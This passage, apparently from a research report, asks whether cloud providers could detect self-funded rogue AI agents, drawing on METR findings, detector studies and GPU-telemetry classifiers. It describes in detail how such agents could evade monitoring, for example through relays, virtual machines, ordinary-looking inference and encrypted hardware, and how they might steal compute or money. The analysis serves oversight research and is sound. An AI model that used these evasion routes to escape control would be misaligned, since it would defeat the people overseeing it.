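With $10,000 and no income, an agent could operate for about 133 days at $75 a day, 67 days at $150, or 15 days at $650. It could last much longer by working only part of the time. Cost therefore seriously limits an agent with no income, but a modest reserve could keep it running long enough to matter to a provider.

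Most of an API-backed agent's money would go to the model company, and the cloud provider might receive only about $20 a month for the small machine. A self-hosted agent would send nearly all of its money to the cloud provider. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees considered eight to sixteen GPUs the minimum for a frontier system. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per GPU, those would cost $576 to $1,152 a day. The agent would owe that rent even when idle, so an agent with irregular work might find it cheaper to buy model access by the token.

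### Whether an agent could earn money and open accounts

In 2024, METR introduced a threat model called rogue replication, which concerns AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down. In its later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that agents developed in the six months to about April 2026 were unlikely to be able to do this. It expected agents would need to be much more reliable at complex operations, particularly when law enforcement or fraud prevention teams were looking for them.

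METR also noted that agents performed worse in messy real situations than on software tests. Some could complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. Running even a small business involves many such ordinary tasks, so success at programming does not show that an agent could earn a steady income.

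That forecast has expired, and newer measurements don't settle the question. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It still regarded limited capability as a more important constraint on catastrophic loss-of-control risk than alignment (whether a model has the goals its developers intend). However, its tests covered software tasks and could not show whether the model could earn enough to pay for its cloud computing.

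Rogue replication is also harder than what a self-funded agent would have to do. METR asked whether agents could gather resources and defend them against determined opponents. A single agent that did freelance programming and paid a modest cloud bill would face much less opposition, at least until somebody noticed it. METR's doubts about rogue replication therefore don't rule out a small self-funded agent, though they aren't evidence that one exists.

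Opening an account has become easier for software. Cloudflare (2026), a company that provides hosting and network services, announced in April 2026 that AI agents could create accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, buy internet domain names and put applications online. It developed the system with the payment company Stripe, and the process works as follows:

1. The agent searches a catalog of the services it can order.
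2. Stripe confirms the identity of the person who has signed in to Stripe. Cloudflare creates an account for that person if there isn't one already, and gives the agent credentials to use it.
3. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which lets Cloudflare charge the customer without the agent seeing the card number.

A human user still has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service. If the Stripe account has no payment method, the agent asks the user to add one. Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider by default, though the user can raise the limit. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price, $100 would buy about 3.3 million output tokens, less than the highly active agent described above uses in a day. But it would pay for a small machine to run an API-backed agent's program.

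The announcement shows that an agent can now sign up, pay and deploy a program with little difficulty. The remaining obstacle is authorization from a person whom Stripe has identified. Cloudflare says that any platform with signed-in users can take over Stripe's role, so the strength of this safeguard will depend on how well each platform checks its users. Automated sign-up also becomes a weaker warning sign, because many accounts opened by software will now belong to ordinary customers.

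Other payment systems depend less on bank accounts and cards. x402, an open standard that Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets a program pay for a web request in digital currency as part of the request. A seller that accepts such payments can charge for each use without asking the buyer to open a conventional account. This would help an agent that already had money and could find a seller of computing or model access willing to deal with it this way, but it would not help the agent earn the money.

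### Agents that steal computing or money

An agent might decide not to pay. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that took over other people's machines instead of renting their own. An agent that did this outside a test would again have a victim, who might notice a slow machine, an unexpected bill or a stolen password. If the agent hijacked a cloud account, the provider could also look for the signs of a takeover that AWS found in the November 2025 campaign.

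The agent could also use its own developer's computing without permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents were significantly weaker at tasks requiring stealth, strategic judgment or an understanding of their adversaries. It also states that METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

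A rogue deployment of this kind would resemble unauthorized mining because it would use computing that someone else was paying for. As the victim, the company could compare the computing in use with the work its staff had approved. A public cloud provider would have the different task of picking out one paying customer among many, so success at finding internal rogue deployments would not show that the provider could find a self-funded agent.

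An agent might also pay its cloud bill with stolen money, in which case some of the signals of non-payment could return even though the bill was settled. In one mining case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged in an indictment that a Singapore citizen named Ho had opened cloud accounts for mining under other people's identities, including those of a Texas resident and the founder of an Indian technology company. If an agent used a real person's identity or card in this way, that person could notice the charge, dispute it and alert the provider.

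How much the provider learns would depend on what the agent had stolen. If the agent paid with a stolen card, the bank could reverse the payment and tell the provider that the charge was disputed. Cryptocurrency payments generally can't be reversed this way, so a victim of cryptocurrency theft would have no charge to dispute with the provider. The victim might not know where the money went, and investigators would have to trace it. The provider might also not find out if the agent earned the money by deceiving its customers, because they might complain to the police or to the website where they hired it, while the provider kept being paid on time.

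Finally, a person or institution might keep paying for an agent that nobody was properly supervising. Bollinger and colleagues describe a scenario in which an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. They consider this kind of situation a more immediate concern than an agent that escapes and gathers its own resources. They found that people tend to review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, and lose track of what it has done. Such an agent would not be self-funded, but the payments for it would look just as ordinary to the cloud provider. The institution would expect the bill and have no reason to complain until someone compared the charges with the work it had authorized.

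## What network connections can reveal

A miner who pays every bill may leave no complaints or debts to investigate, but still has to contact a mining pool, and the cloud provider can see that connection. AI agents leave much weaker network evidence. An agent that hosts its own model doesn't have to contact any outside model service, and one that uses a model through an API contacts services that many legitimate customers also use.

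### Why a pool connection is strong evidence

A connection to a mining pool is good evidence of mining because miners normally need one, the traffic is distinctive, and few other customers have a reason to connect to a pool.

Few miners can afford to work without a pool. They can switch pools or send the traffic through a relay, but they still have to exchange messages with a pool.

Mining traffic is distinctive because most pools use a version of Stratum, a protocol in which the pool sends out jobs and the miner returns partial results to prove its work. Even when the messages are encrypted, their timing can reveal mining. A pool sends new jobs whenever somebody completes a block, the batch of transactions that earns new coins. Those times are public, so a detector can compare them with the bursts of traffic on a suspicious connection. An investigator can also contact the suspected pool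 and see whether it replies in a mining protocol.

Detectors that use timing can be quite accurate. *Cryptomining Traffic Detection via Statistical Filtering and Deep Learning* (2026) describes one that discards obviously irrelevant traffic, then uses a neural network to find patterns in the timestamps of the rest. It had a false-negative rate of 2.57% and a false-positive rate of 0.10%. The test combined real mining traffic with simulated campus traffic, so the detector might raise more false alarms on a real network.

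Most businesses have no reason to contact a mining pool. Approved miners and security researchers may do so, but a provider can ask them why.

The value of a connection as evidence can be written as a ratio:

P(connection | target) ÷ P(connection | other customer)

The strength of a network connection as evidence is the chance that a customer of the kind being looked for makes it, divided by the chance that any other customer does. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of miners contact a recognizable mining pool and one in 10,000 other customers does. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,500, so a miner is 9,500 times as likely as another customer to make the connection. A ratio that high can justify an investigation after a single pool connection, although the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how rare miners are.

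### The same tests applied to AI agents

| Test | Miner in a pool | Self-hosted agent | API-backed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need a particular connection? | Yes, to receive work and return results | No, because the model runs on the rented machines | Yes, to a model company or an intermediary |
| Is the traffic distinctive? | Yes, in both format and timing | Mostly ordinary web traffic | Partly, if the provider can recognize the service |
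| Do few other customers make the connection? | Yes | No | No |

A self-hosted agent fails all three tests. Somebody has to put the model on the machine, perhaps by downloading it from a public site such as Hugging Face, but every other customer who runs an open model has to do the same. After that, the agent needs only the connections its tasks require, such as visits to websites. Bollinger and colleagues expect an agent that runs entirely on its operator's own hardware to use standard web protocols, so its traffic would blend in with ordinary browsing. Renting the hardware doesn't make that traffic any more unusual.

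An API-backed agent passes the first test, because it can't reason without contacting a model. But it may not connect directly to a model company. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes other routes: cloud platforms resell models under the customer's own subdomain, companies such as OpenRouter resell hundreds of models through one service, and relays pass requests on from domains with unrelated names. The paper's catalog of services that agents contact has 184 entries, and an agent that used an unknown relay would not match any of them.

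Recognizing the address can also be difficult. Many model services use content-delivery networks, which serve unrelated websites from the same addresses, so an address alone is weak evidence of which service a customer is using. Anthropic is an exception, since it publishes address ranges dedicated to its API. A cloud provider may still be able to identify other services if it sees the domain name lookup.

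The third test is the most damaging. According to figures that *Detecting Shadow AI* cites, more than 1.1 million public code repositories use a software kit for calling language models. The figure doesn't measure how many cloud customers use such a kit, but that number must be large.

Suppose that every API-backed agent contacts a model service, and that one in 20 other customers does too. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, which is useful but far below the 9,500 for mining. The connection doesn't help a provider distinguish a rogue API-backed agent from one that a business runs properly, because both contact a model service and the ratio is 1.

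### The dispute over traffic to model services

The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed seem to disagree about whether this traffic is useful. Their chapter on infrastructure draws on four of the study's 14 interviews. A cybersecurity director described monitoring traffic to the addresses of inference providers as "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." A software engineer who had built AI products said of agents and humans that "it will be futile to try and determine the differences between them."

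The director argues that the most capable models need many GPUs and that only a few companies run them at scale. An agent that relies on such a model therefore has to send its requests to one of those companies. Bollinger and colleagues call this point the inference chokepoint. An agent that can manage with a smaller model on rented GPUs avoids it.

The engineer argued that technical traces are becoming less useful for telling agents from people, because agents increasingly work through the same devices, browsers and network connections as people do. The engineer recommended that defenders treat agents as they would human actors and apply the same security practices to both.

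These claims are compatible. An agent that depends on a leading model must pass through the chokepoint, but so must many people and ordinary programs. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that legitimate developers now send so much traffic to model companies that volume alone is not a reliable signal. They expect anomalies to appear only when the scale or timing is unusual. They don't estimate how much of the traffic is legitimate, and the director calls the strategy the most reliable one available but doesn't give a detection rate.

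Neither expert's claim settles whether anyone is responsible for the agent. A provider that sees a machine alternate between calls to a model company and visits to other websites might reasonably suspect that it hosts an agent. But the METR researcher's agents, which ran on a rented machine with a paid API key, could have produced the same pattern, so the traffic may not show that nobody is in charge.

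Looking for anomalies may not help much. A security engineer in the same group of interviews recalled years of attempts to flag abnormal server behavior automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that." Handwritten signatures for known threats worked better. A mining pool's address is a good signature. A model company's address can be just as easy to recognize, but contacting it is not a threat.

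Constant activity is also weak evidence. Bollinger and colleagues list activity at a pace no human could sustain as a possible trace, but give it a low detection value because an agent can easily imitate human timing. An agent on a rented server wouldn't need to do this, since websites and databases also run all night.

Network evidence becomes much stronger if the agent attacks or spreads to other machines. One interviewee expected a spreading agent to leave traces like those of a swarm of bots. A provider could act on those traces without deciding whether an AI was behind them. A self-funded agent that only did paid work would not leave such traces.

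### Agents and their behavioral twins

*Detecting Shadow AI* tested how well its program, Agent Detector, finds unapproved agents on the computers where they run. The paper argues that such a detector can't rely on behavior alone, because every agent has a possible "behavioral twin," a program that does exactly the same things but contacts an ordinary service instead of a language model.

Some detectors might use only a program's behavior, such as the other programs it starts and the timing of its connections, and not the identity of its software or of the services it contacts. Such a detector cannot distinguish an agent from another program that behaves the same way. It either flags both and raises a false alarm about the other program, or ignores both and misses the agent.

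The tests used 12 synthetic agents, nine harmless workloads and three AI components that were not agents by themselves. Each agent repeatedly contacted a model service or a stand-in for one. Meanwhile, one agent controlled a browser, and the others sent harmless commands to a shell (a program that carries out typed commands). Agents that contacted real model companies used invalid keys, so they received no model responses. Three of the harmless workloads ran the agents' scripts but contacted Microsoft Graph or one of two public software registries instead of a model service. Five were common programming jobs, such as installing a package. The ninth was a program that repeatedly ran a common developer tool after inheriting a setting that normally directs software to a language model.

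The researchers ran everything five times on one Windows laptop with standard user rights, and five more times with administrator rights. Each test lasted about half a minute. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors:

- The name detector flagged programs whose file names matched known AI tools.
- The interpreter rule flagged any program for running scripts that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell.
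- The broad rule flagged any program at all with such a connection and a shell.

The results with standard user rights, counting a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs, were as follows.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Agents missed | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name detector | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 3 | 4 | 44% |
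| Broad rule | 10 | 2 | 4 | 44% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. Among the laptop's ordinary software, the broad rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop. Agent Detector avoided these mistakes because it first checked whether a program was communicating with a language model, and only then whether it was running commands.

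Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and it found only 11 of the 12 when it had administrator rights. The researchers acknowledge that they had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed some of the same tests. The tests included only nine harmless workloads. Even if these were a random sample of ordinary software, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 34%, using a standard 95% confidence interval.

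In three additional tests of its limits, Agent Detector missed an agent that used an unknown relay, an agent that ran for only five seconds, and an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. Timing also caused misses. One agent opened a connection only for each call, and the program found it in 15 of 40 scans (38%) run at random moments.

To identify services behind content-delivery networks, the program relied on the laptop's temporary record of recent domain name lookups. That record expired within five minutes, even when the agent's connection stayed open. Agent Detector is meant to scan once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that kept one such connection open for a long time.

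### A company's computers and a provider's network

A company that runs Agent Detector can see which program opened a connection, what else that program started, and how it was configured. A cloud provider usually sees only that a customer's machine contacted a particular address. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that, in network traffic, an unapproved script looks the same as an approved application that calls the same model company.

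Agent Detector missed the agent in the Linux virtual machine because the laptop's lists of programs and connections did not include those inside the virtual machine. A cloud provider is also outside its customers' virtual machines, although it can see their network traffic.

The provider can watch connections continuously, so it may catch an agent that an hourly scan would miss because the agent was idle at the time. If customers use the provider's domain name lookup service, the provider can also keep a record of those lookups after a customer's machine has discarded them.

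But the company has a list of approved tools, which is more important. Any agent it finds that isn't on the list violates its policy. A cloud provider has no such list because its customers decide which agents to run.

Agent Detector also relies on having an employee to inform. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice and records the user's acceptance. According to the paper, any program running under the user's account could create the same record. If a provider sent a similar notice to the holder of a rogue agent's account, the agent itself might accept it.

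The problem of twins is therefore worse for a cloud provider. Agent Detector could separate agents from their twins because the twins contacted different services. But a rogue agent and an agent that a business supervises can run the same program, call the same model and do the same job. β and ι are then the same for both agents, so a detector that uses only those two kinds of information can't separate them.

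### Identifying agents from encrypted traffic

Real agents may still differ in ways the simple rules left out. Encryption hides a message's content but not its size or timing, and researchers have used both to work out what an agent is doing.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tried to identify which of 50 known agents a person was using. They divided encrypted traffic into short intervals, measured the number of packets and the amount of data in each, and trained a neural network on the results. It identified the correct agent 86.7% of the time and recognized five broad kinds of behavior with 94.1% accuracy. The median score for identifying agents was somewhat lower when the tests included agents that the network had never seen.

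The test favored the detector because Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to make each agent perform its characteristic task. They point out that casual questions often produce generic traffic. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that they also observed the connection between a user and an agent. A provider hosting an API-backed agent would instead see the agent's connections to its model and to the websites it visits. Identifying a popular agent program also doesn't reveal who is responsible for a particular copy of it.

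In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a cloud provider's view by running agents on cloud servers and recording all the traffic in and out, along with logs of what the agents were doing. The dataset covers 3,114 runs of 20 tasks. Most runs were ordinary jobs, such as answering questions or writing code, but 416 involved cybersecurity misuse. They then tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods, which could use packet sizes, directions and timing but not addresses.

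All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at separating misuse from ordinary work, but a program that called every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate, because the test set contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about two of the harmless runs.

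How well the methods worked depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox. Attacking a website creates unusual connections, but writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing any other code. Some methods did relatively well on all three kinds of misuse, so the traffic contains some useful information even when the harmful part is encrypted.

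Li and colleagues also tested how well the methods could sort runs into five broad categories of work, and the best was right 72.7% of the time. When they retrained eight of the methods on only the calls to the model, average accuracy was 5.56 percentage points higher than with all the traffic. A provider that recorded an API-backed agent's calls to a model company might therefore learn something about the agent's work without reading any messages.

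These results may not carry over to real networks. Li and colleagues tested a limited range of agents, partly in controlled environments where the timing may differ from normal use. A provider could get better results by using the addresses that the researchers hid. But it would also have to distinguish agents from other software, which produces most of the traffic on a cloud network. The benchmark does not cover this task because every run in the dataset came from an AI agent.

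Another obstacle is that Li and colleagues labeled each run by its task, not by whether anyone had authorized the agent to do it. If a rogue agent earned its money through honest programming, even a classifier that made no mistakes would group it with the harmless coding runs.

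## What a workload's pattern can reveal

A provider can monitor the hardware a customer uses as well as the customer's network traffic. Researchers have used GPU telemetry to distinguish kinds of computation with high accuracy. A provider could therefore probably tell that a customer was running an AI model, but it wouldn't know whether anyone was responsible for what the model did.

### Steady and uneven load

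A mining program always has another input to try, so it can keep a processor fully busy for weeks. An inference server has work only when a request arrives, so Heim and colleagues expect a chip's core activity to vary during inference and to stay fairly constant during training.

An agent also adds gaps, because the GPUs may sit idle while it carries out each step the model generates, such as running a program or loading a web page. In a hypothetical case where each step took 20 seconds to generate and 40 seconds to carry out, the GPUs would be busy a third of the time.

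But a lot of inference produces a steadier load. A company that serves a model to many users combines their requests into batches, and if enough requests arrive, its GPUs run near capacity. A self-hosted agent also has a reason to avoid gaps, because it pays for its GPUs even when they are idle. It might work on several jobs at once, which would make the combined load smoother than the load from any single job.

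Mining doesn't have to be steady either, because miners can slow down if they accept lower earnings. Rahman and Tajdari compare this loss to the speed a developer would lose by disguising AI training as something else.

Rahman and Tajdari also measured how closely heavy inference can resemble training in arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 (35.3%) fell within the range typical of training.

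Language models can fall on either side of that boundary. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together, and its arithmetic intensity can nearly match that of training. It writes a reply one token at a time, and more of that work is moving data. An agent whose model rereads a long record of earlier work at every step might therefore load the GPU quite heavily. Rahman and Tajdari chose these configurations as difficult cases, so ordinary inference probably overlaps less with training. Still, a provider could not identify inference just by looking for lightly loaded GPUs.

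When an agent calls its model through an API, its cloud provider gets no GPU readings from it. The model company can measure its own GPUs, but if it processes many customers' requests in one batch, the readings cover the whole batch. It would learn more about a particular agent from the requests and the account that sent them.

### How well telemetry identifies training

Rahman and Tajdari wanted to know whether a cloud provider or a regulator could detect AI training that a developer was trying to hide. They carried out 1,404 runs, using about 117 hours of GPU time, on nine models of NVIDIA GPU ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 were either idle GPUs or other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise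 the training.

The researchers took the nine GPU readings once a second, divided the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows, and calculated 166 features for each window. Some features were simple averages, while others described the pattern over time, such as whether the power draw rose and fell at regular intervals or how often the GPU went idle. They used these features to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees (400 here).

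The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of the windows from runs it had not seen before. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows and mistook 3.06% of the windows of inference or other work for training. Even a false-positive rate that low can matter a great deal to a provider with many customers. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

The method also transferred well between GPU models. Gangwal and colleagues had found that a mining profile learned on one processor did not work on another. Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the remaining one, and it was more than 99% accurate whichever model they left out. A provider might be able to use one classifier on several kinds of GPU, including new ones. The training data need some variety, because classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data center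 chips.

The results for disguised training were more mixed. Over five rounds, the researchers devised disguises, checked which ones fooled the classifier, and retrained it on examples of them. The retrained classifier detected every type of disguise it had seen. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises that someone could devise without knowing the classifier's inner workings. For disguises designed by studying the inner workings of an earlier version, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

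Those weaker results matter a great deal to a regulator looking for secret training, but much less to a provider looking for rogue agents. A developer hiding a training run needs the classifier to make a mistake, whereas an agent that only runs inference escapes notice when the classifier correctly labels its workload "not training".

The study has other limits. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time and assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings. Many companies run inference on servers that answer many users at once, but the study did not include such a server, so the classifier's error rate on them is unknown.

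A provider may also have trouble getting the readings. Heim and colleagues note that core activity and memory traffic are difficult to collect when a customer rents a whole physical server and controls its software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) add in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs offer only limited telemetry that an outsider can trust. They sought ways to check how people use powerful chips when neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy. Their concerns, too, included hardware being used for training without anyone noticing.

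### Why training stands out

A model produces an output through a forward pass, in which the computer combines the input with the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that the model learned in training. Inference needs only forward passes, while training also needs backward passes, in which the computer works back through the model to calculate how each weight should change.

Rahman and Tajdari put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass. If a forward pass over some text takes F calculations, training on the same text takes

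F + 2F = 3F

calculations, and roughly three times the energy. A developer can spread this work out or do less of it, but can't skip the backward pass without giving up the updates to the weights. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect features based on energy to become more important as developers learn to hide other signs of training.

The computer then has to update the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update made training particularly recognizable in the power draw of an NVIDIA H200 GPU.

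The factor of three applies only to equal amounts of text. A provider normally doesn't know how much text a customer has processed, and inference on three times as much text would use about as much energy as the training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows more generally that workloads with very different amounts of computation can draw exactly the same power, so power readings alone put only weak limits on what a customer could be hiding.

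Rahman and Tajdari dealt with part of this problem by splitting the classification into two stages. In the version they propose for practical use, the first stage identifies whether the work is AI, and relies heavily on levels such as peak memory use and power draw. The second stage separates training from inference using only the pattern over time, so a heavily loaded inference server should not be classified as training just because it uses a lot of power.

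None of this helps a provider find an agent that only runs inference. The agent's model makes forward passes, as other customers' models do, and the computation is the same whether or not a person is responsible for it. If the agent trained its model further, backward passes would also appear in the workload's pattern. But many legitimate customers fine-tune models, which means training them a little more on a small set of examples, so the provider would only have detected another permitted activity.

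### Recognizing inference and its varieties

Telemetry can distinguish inference from both training and non-AI work. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power draw of a single H200 while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. They collected 930 five-second recordings and used a classifier to sort them into training, inference and other work. The classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on.

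This is good evidence that inference has a recognizable physical signature, at least on one GPU under controlled conditions. NVIDIA's chips already supply readings once a second, but detecting this signature would take additional equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe that took ten million samples a second. They found that most of the relevant signal lay below about 20,000 cycles per second, so a slower instrument might be enough.

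A provider might also want to distinguish one kind of inference from another. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a system called WAVE (2026) identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 detailed counters inside the GPU. Reading those counters added 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A one-minute job would therefore take 13 to 54 minutes, which few customers would tolerate.

The system's accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks only whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as somebody claims. This could expose a service that charged for a large model and ran a smaller one. It would be less useful for finding a rogue agent, because many ordinary customers also run large models.

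Heim and colleagues cited an earlier result in 2024 as evidence that workload classification was feasible. Researchers had used data from more than 3,000 GPU workloads at an MIT computing center to train classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues gave three reasons why a provider might not do as well:

- In most of this research, the authors had generated the labeled data by running the workloads themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than those of real customers.
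- The tests covered few hardware configurations and scales.
- An error rate of 5% could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari partly answer the second objection by using nine GPU models, and their error rate is lower. The first objection still applies, because they also ran the workloads themselves. Heim and colleagues also warn that the telemetry of a given kind of work changes as developers adopt new model designs and more efficient methods, so a provider would have to keep updating its classifier.

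### The kind of computation and the person responsible

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of computation a customer is running. How useful that is depends on the rules for that kind of computation.

| Kind of work | How rules treat it | What the provider still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | Google Cloud forbids it without written approval | Whether the customer has approval |
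| Large-scale AI training | Some past and proposed rules require reports or set limits above a certain amount of computing | How much computing the customer used, and whether it met the requirements |
| Inference | Providers sell it, and at least one proposal to restrict training explicitly allows it | Whether anyone is responsible for it |

The provider can usually answer the remaining question about mining from its own records, but answering it for training may require a calculation and a check of the customer's reports. A U.S. executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under a rule like that, an investigator who recognizes a large training run has most of the information needed to tell whether the developer had to report it.

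Almost nothing is known yet about what an inference workload's pattern can reveal. Much of the research on classifying AI workloads is about enforcing rules on training, so it treats inference as the harmless alternative. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data center with one dominant workload, either training or inference, and evaluates how reliably a detector can distinguish the two. Its statistical test treats inference as the normal case, so a data center full of rogue agents running inference would pass.

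Suppose a programmer rents eight GPUs, installs a public model, and sets up an agent to do small coding jobs for money. The programmer then dies, and nobody else knows about the agent, which keeps working and pays the rent from its earnings. It is now a self-funded rogue agent because no one is responsible for it. But the GPUs are still running the same model on the same kind of jobs, so their power draw, memory use and load need not have changed.

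The comparison used earlier for network connections also works for telemetry. The value of a set of readings as evidence is

P(readings | rogue agent's inference) ÷ P(readings | other customer's inference)

If the agent runs the same software as other customers and does similar jobs, this ratio is close to 1, and the readings don't favor either explanation. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier might occasionally mistake the agent's inference for training and flag it. But it should make that mistake about as often for other customers with similar workloads, so the flag would not be evidence of a rogue agent.

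Agents might still use GPUs differently from other customers. A chatbot probably has more work when its users are awake, while an agent may work at a constant pace through the night. An agent's model may also spend more of its time reading long prompts. These guesses are reasonable but can't be tested with Rahman and Tajdari's data, because their 264 runs of language model inference don't compare agents with chatbots, or supervised agents with unsupervised ones. If such differences exist, a provider might be able to identify customers who run agents. It would then have to separate rogue agents from those that businesses run properly, and there is no obvious reason why their telemetry should differ.

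Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could make classification more informative by asking customers to declare what they intend to run, then checking the declarations against telemetry. If a customer claimed to be rendering films but was running a language model, the false declaration would be a reason to investigate, even though inference is allowed. Parks's claim to be building a training company might have failed such a check, since he was mining. An agent has less reason to lie. It could declare that it was running a language model to write software, and the telemetry would match its declaration.

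### Recognizing a stolen model

The nearest equivalent to the hash of a mining program would be a fingerprint of a model's weights. If an agent had copied its own unreleased weights out of the company that developed it, a provider that recognized them on an unapproved account would have strong evidence of theft, because no ordinary customer should have them. The company would also have good reason to help the provider look for them.

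No one seems to have published a test of whether a cloud provider could recognize stolen weights this way, so any estimate of whether it would work has to rely on how models run and on research on related problems.

The provider would first need fingerprints of the model's weights from the company. Hashes should be safe to share, because nobody could reconstruct the weights from them. The provider would also need a list of accounts with permission to run the model, since AI companies rent cloud machines themselves and sell some of their models through cloud platforms. If files on any other account matched the fingerprints exactly, the provider could be almost certain that they were a copy of the model.

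An inexact copy would be harder to recognize, because changing even one number in a block of weights changes that block's hash. People who run models often store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or fine-tune them for a particular task, and both change many of the numbers.

Google's scanner can recognize an altered mining program by the constants that the program has to keep. A model's weights have no such fixed part, since a slightly altered model usually works about as well as the original. A provider could look for weights similar to the stolen ones, but it might need a large sample of the originals. An AI company would be reluctant to share that sample, especially after a theft.

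The provider would also have to read the GPU's own memory, which holds most of a running model's weights. Google's scanner reads the virtual machine's memory. The weights may pass through that memory as the model loads, but a scan every 30 minutes could easily miss them. In 2024, Heim and colleagues concluded that it was "not currently possible" for providers to detect training by watching for changes to the weights in memory. Identifying whose weights they were would probably be harder.

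The forum post *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* describes using records of a processor's activity to reconstruct how a program running a model arranges its data in memory. The researchers first did this for inference on ordinary processors, then extended it to GPUs. This could help a provider find the weights, but the provider would still have to identify the model.

WAVE's size check could narrow the possibilities by ruling out models that are much too small or too large. Its tests used claimed sizes 25% above or below the true one, and several unrelated models could easily fall within that margin.

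Scanning GPU memory would also reduce customers' privacy. A running language model keeps intermediate results from the current conversation in the same memory as its weights. According to *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), anyone who can read that memory can observe these results, which threatens the privacy of users' prompts. A provider that scanned for stolen weights might therefore gain access to innocent customers' conversations. Telemetry avoids this problem, which Rahman and Tajdari consider a major advantage on shared cloud machines.

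*CloakLM* (2026) proposes obscuring how a model is laid out in GPU memory to make it harder to steal. If companies adopted this kind of protection, a cloud provider would probably also find it harder to recognize any model in memory, including a stolen one.

A fingerprint cannot distinguish a rogue agent running an open-weight model from any other customer running it, because anyone can download the weights. If 1,000 customers ran the same model and one was a rogue agent, even a perfect fingerprint would match all 1,000. The agent would also have stolen nothing, so no company would be looking for the copy.

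Fingerprints would therefore help detect only self-hosted agents that run unreleased weights. But these agents might be especially worrying, since an AI company may keep its most capable models unreleased.

Google's mining scanner doesn't work on machines that encrypt their memory, and a scanner for model weights would presumably have the same problem if the encryption covered the GPU's memory. The provider would still have its account, billing and network records. It could probably also measure power draw from outside the machine, and might then recognize inference without knowing which model was running.

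Renting an encrypted machine is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that the computation needs full access to the weights, inputs and outputs, which the parties may want to keep secret for business, security, privacy or legal reasons. A hospital that sent patient records to a model would have reason to want encryption, as would an AI company that ran its own weights on someone else's hardware.

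Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further development, the kind of hardware used in encrypted machines could let customers prove facts about their workloads without revealing the data. A provider could then ask for proof that a machine was running a model the customer was entitled to use. Requiring this proof from everyone who rents encrypted machines might keep stolen models off them, but an agent running an open-weight model could supply the proof honestly.

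## Why rarity and missing examples matter

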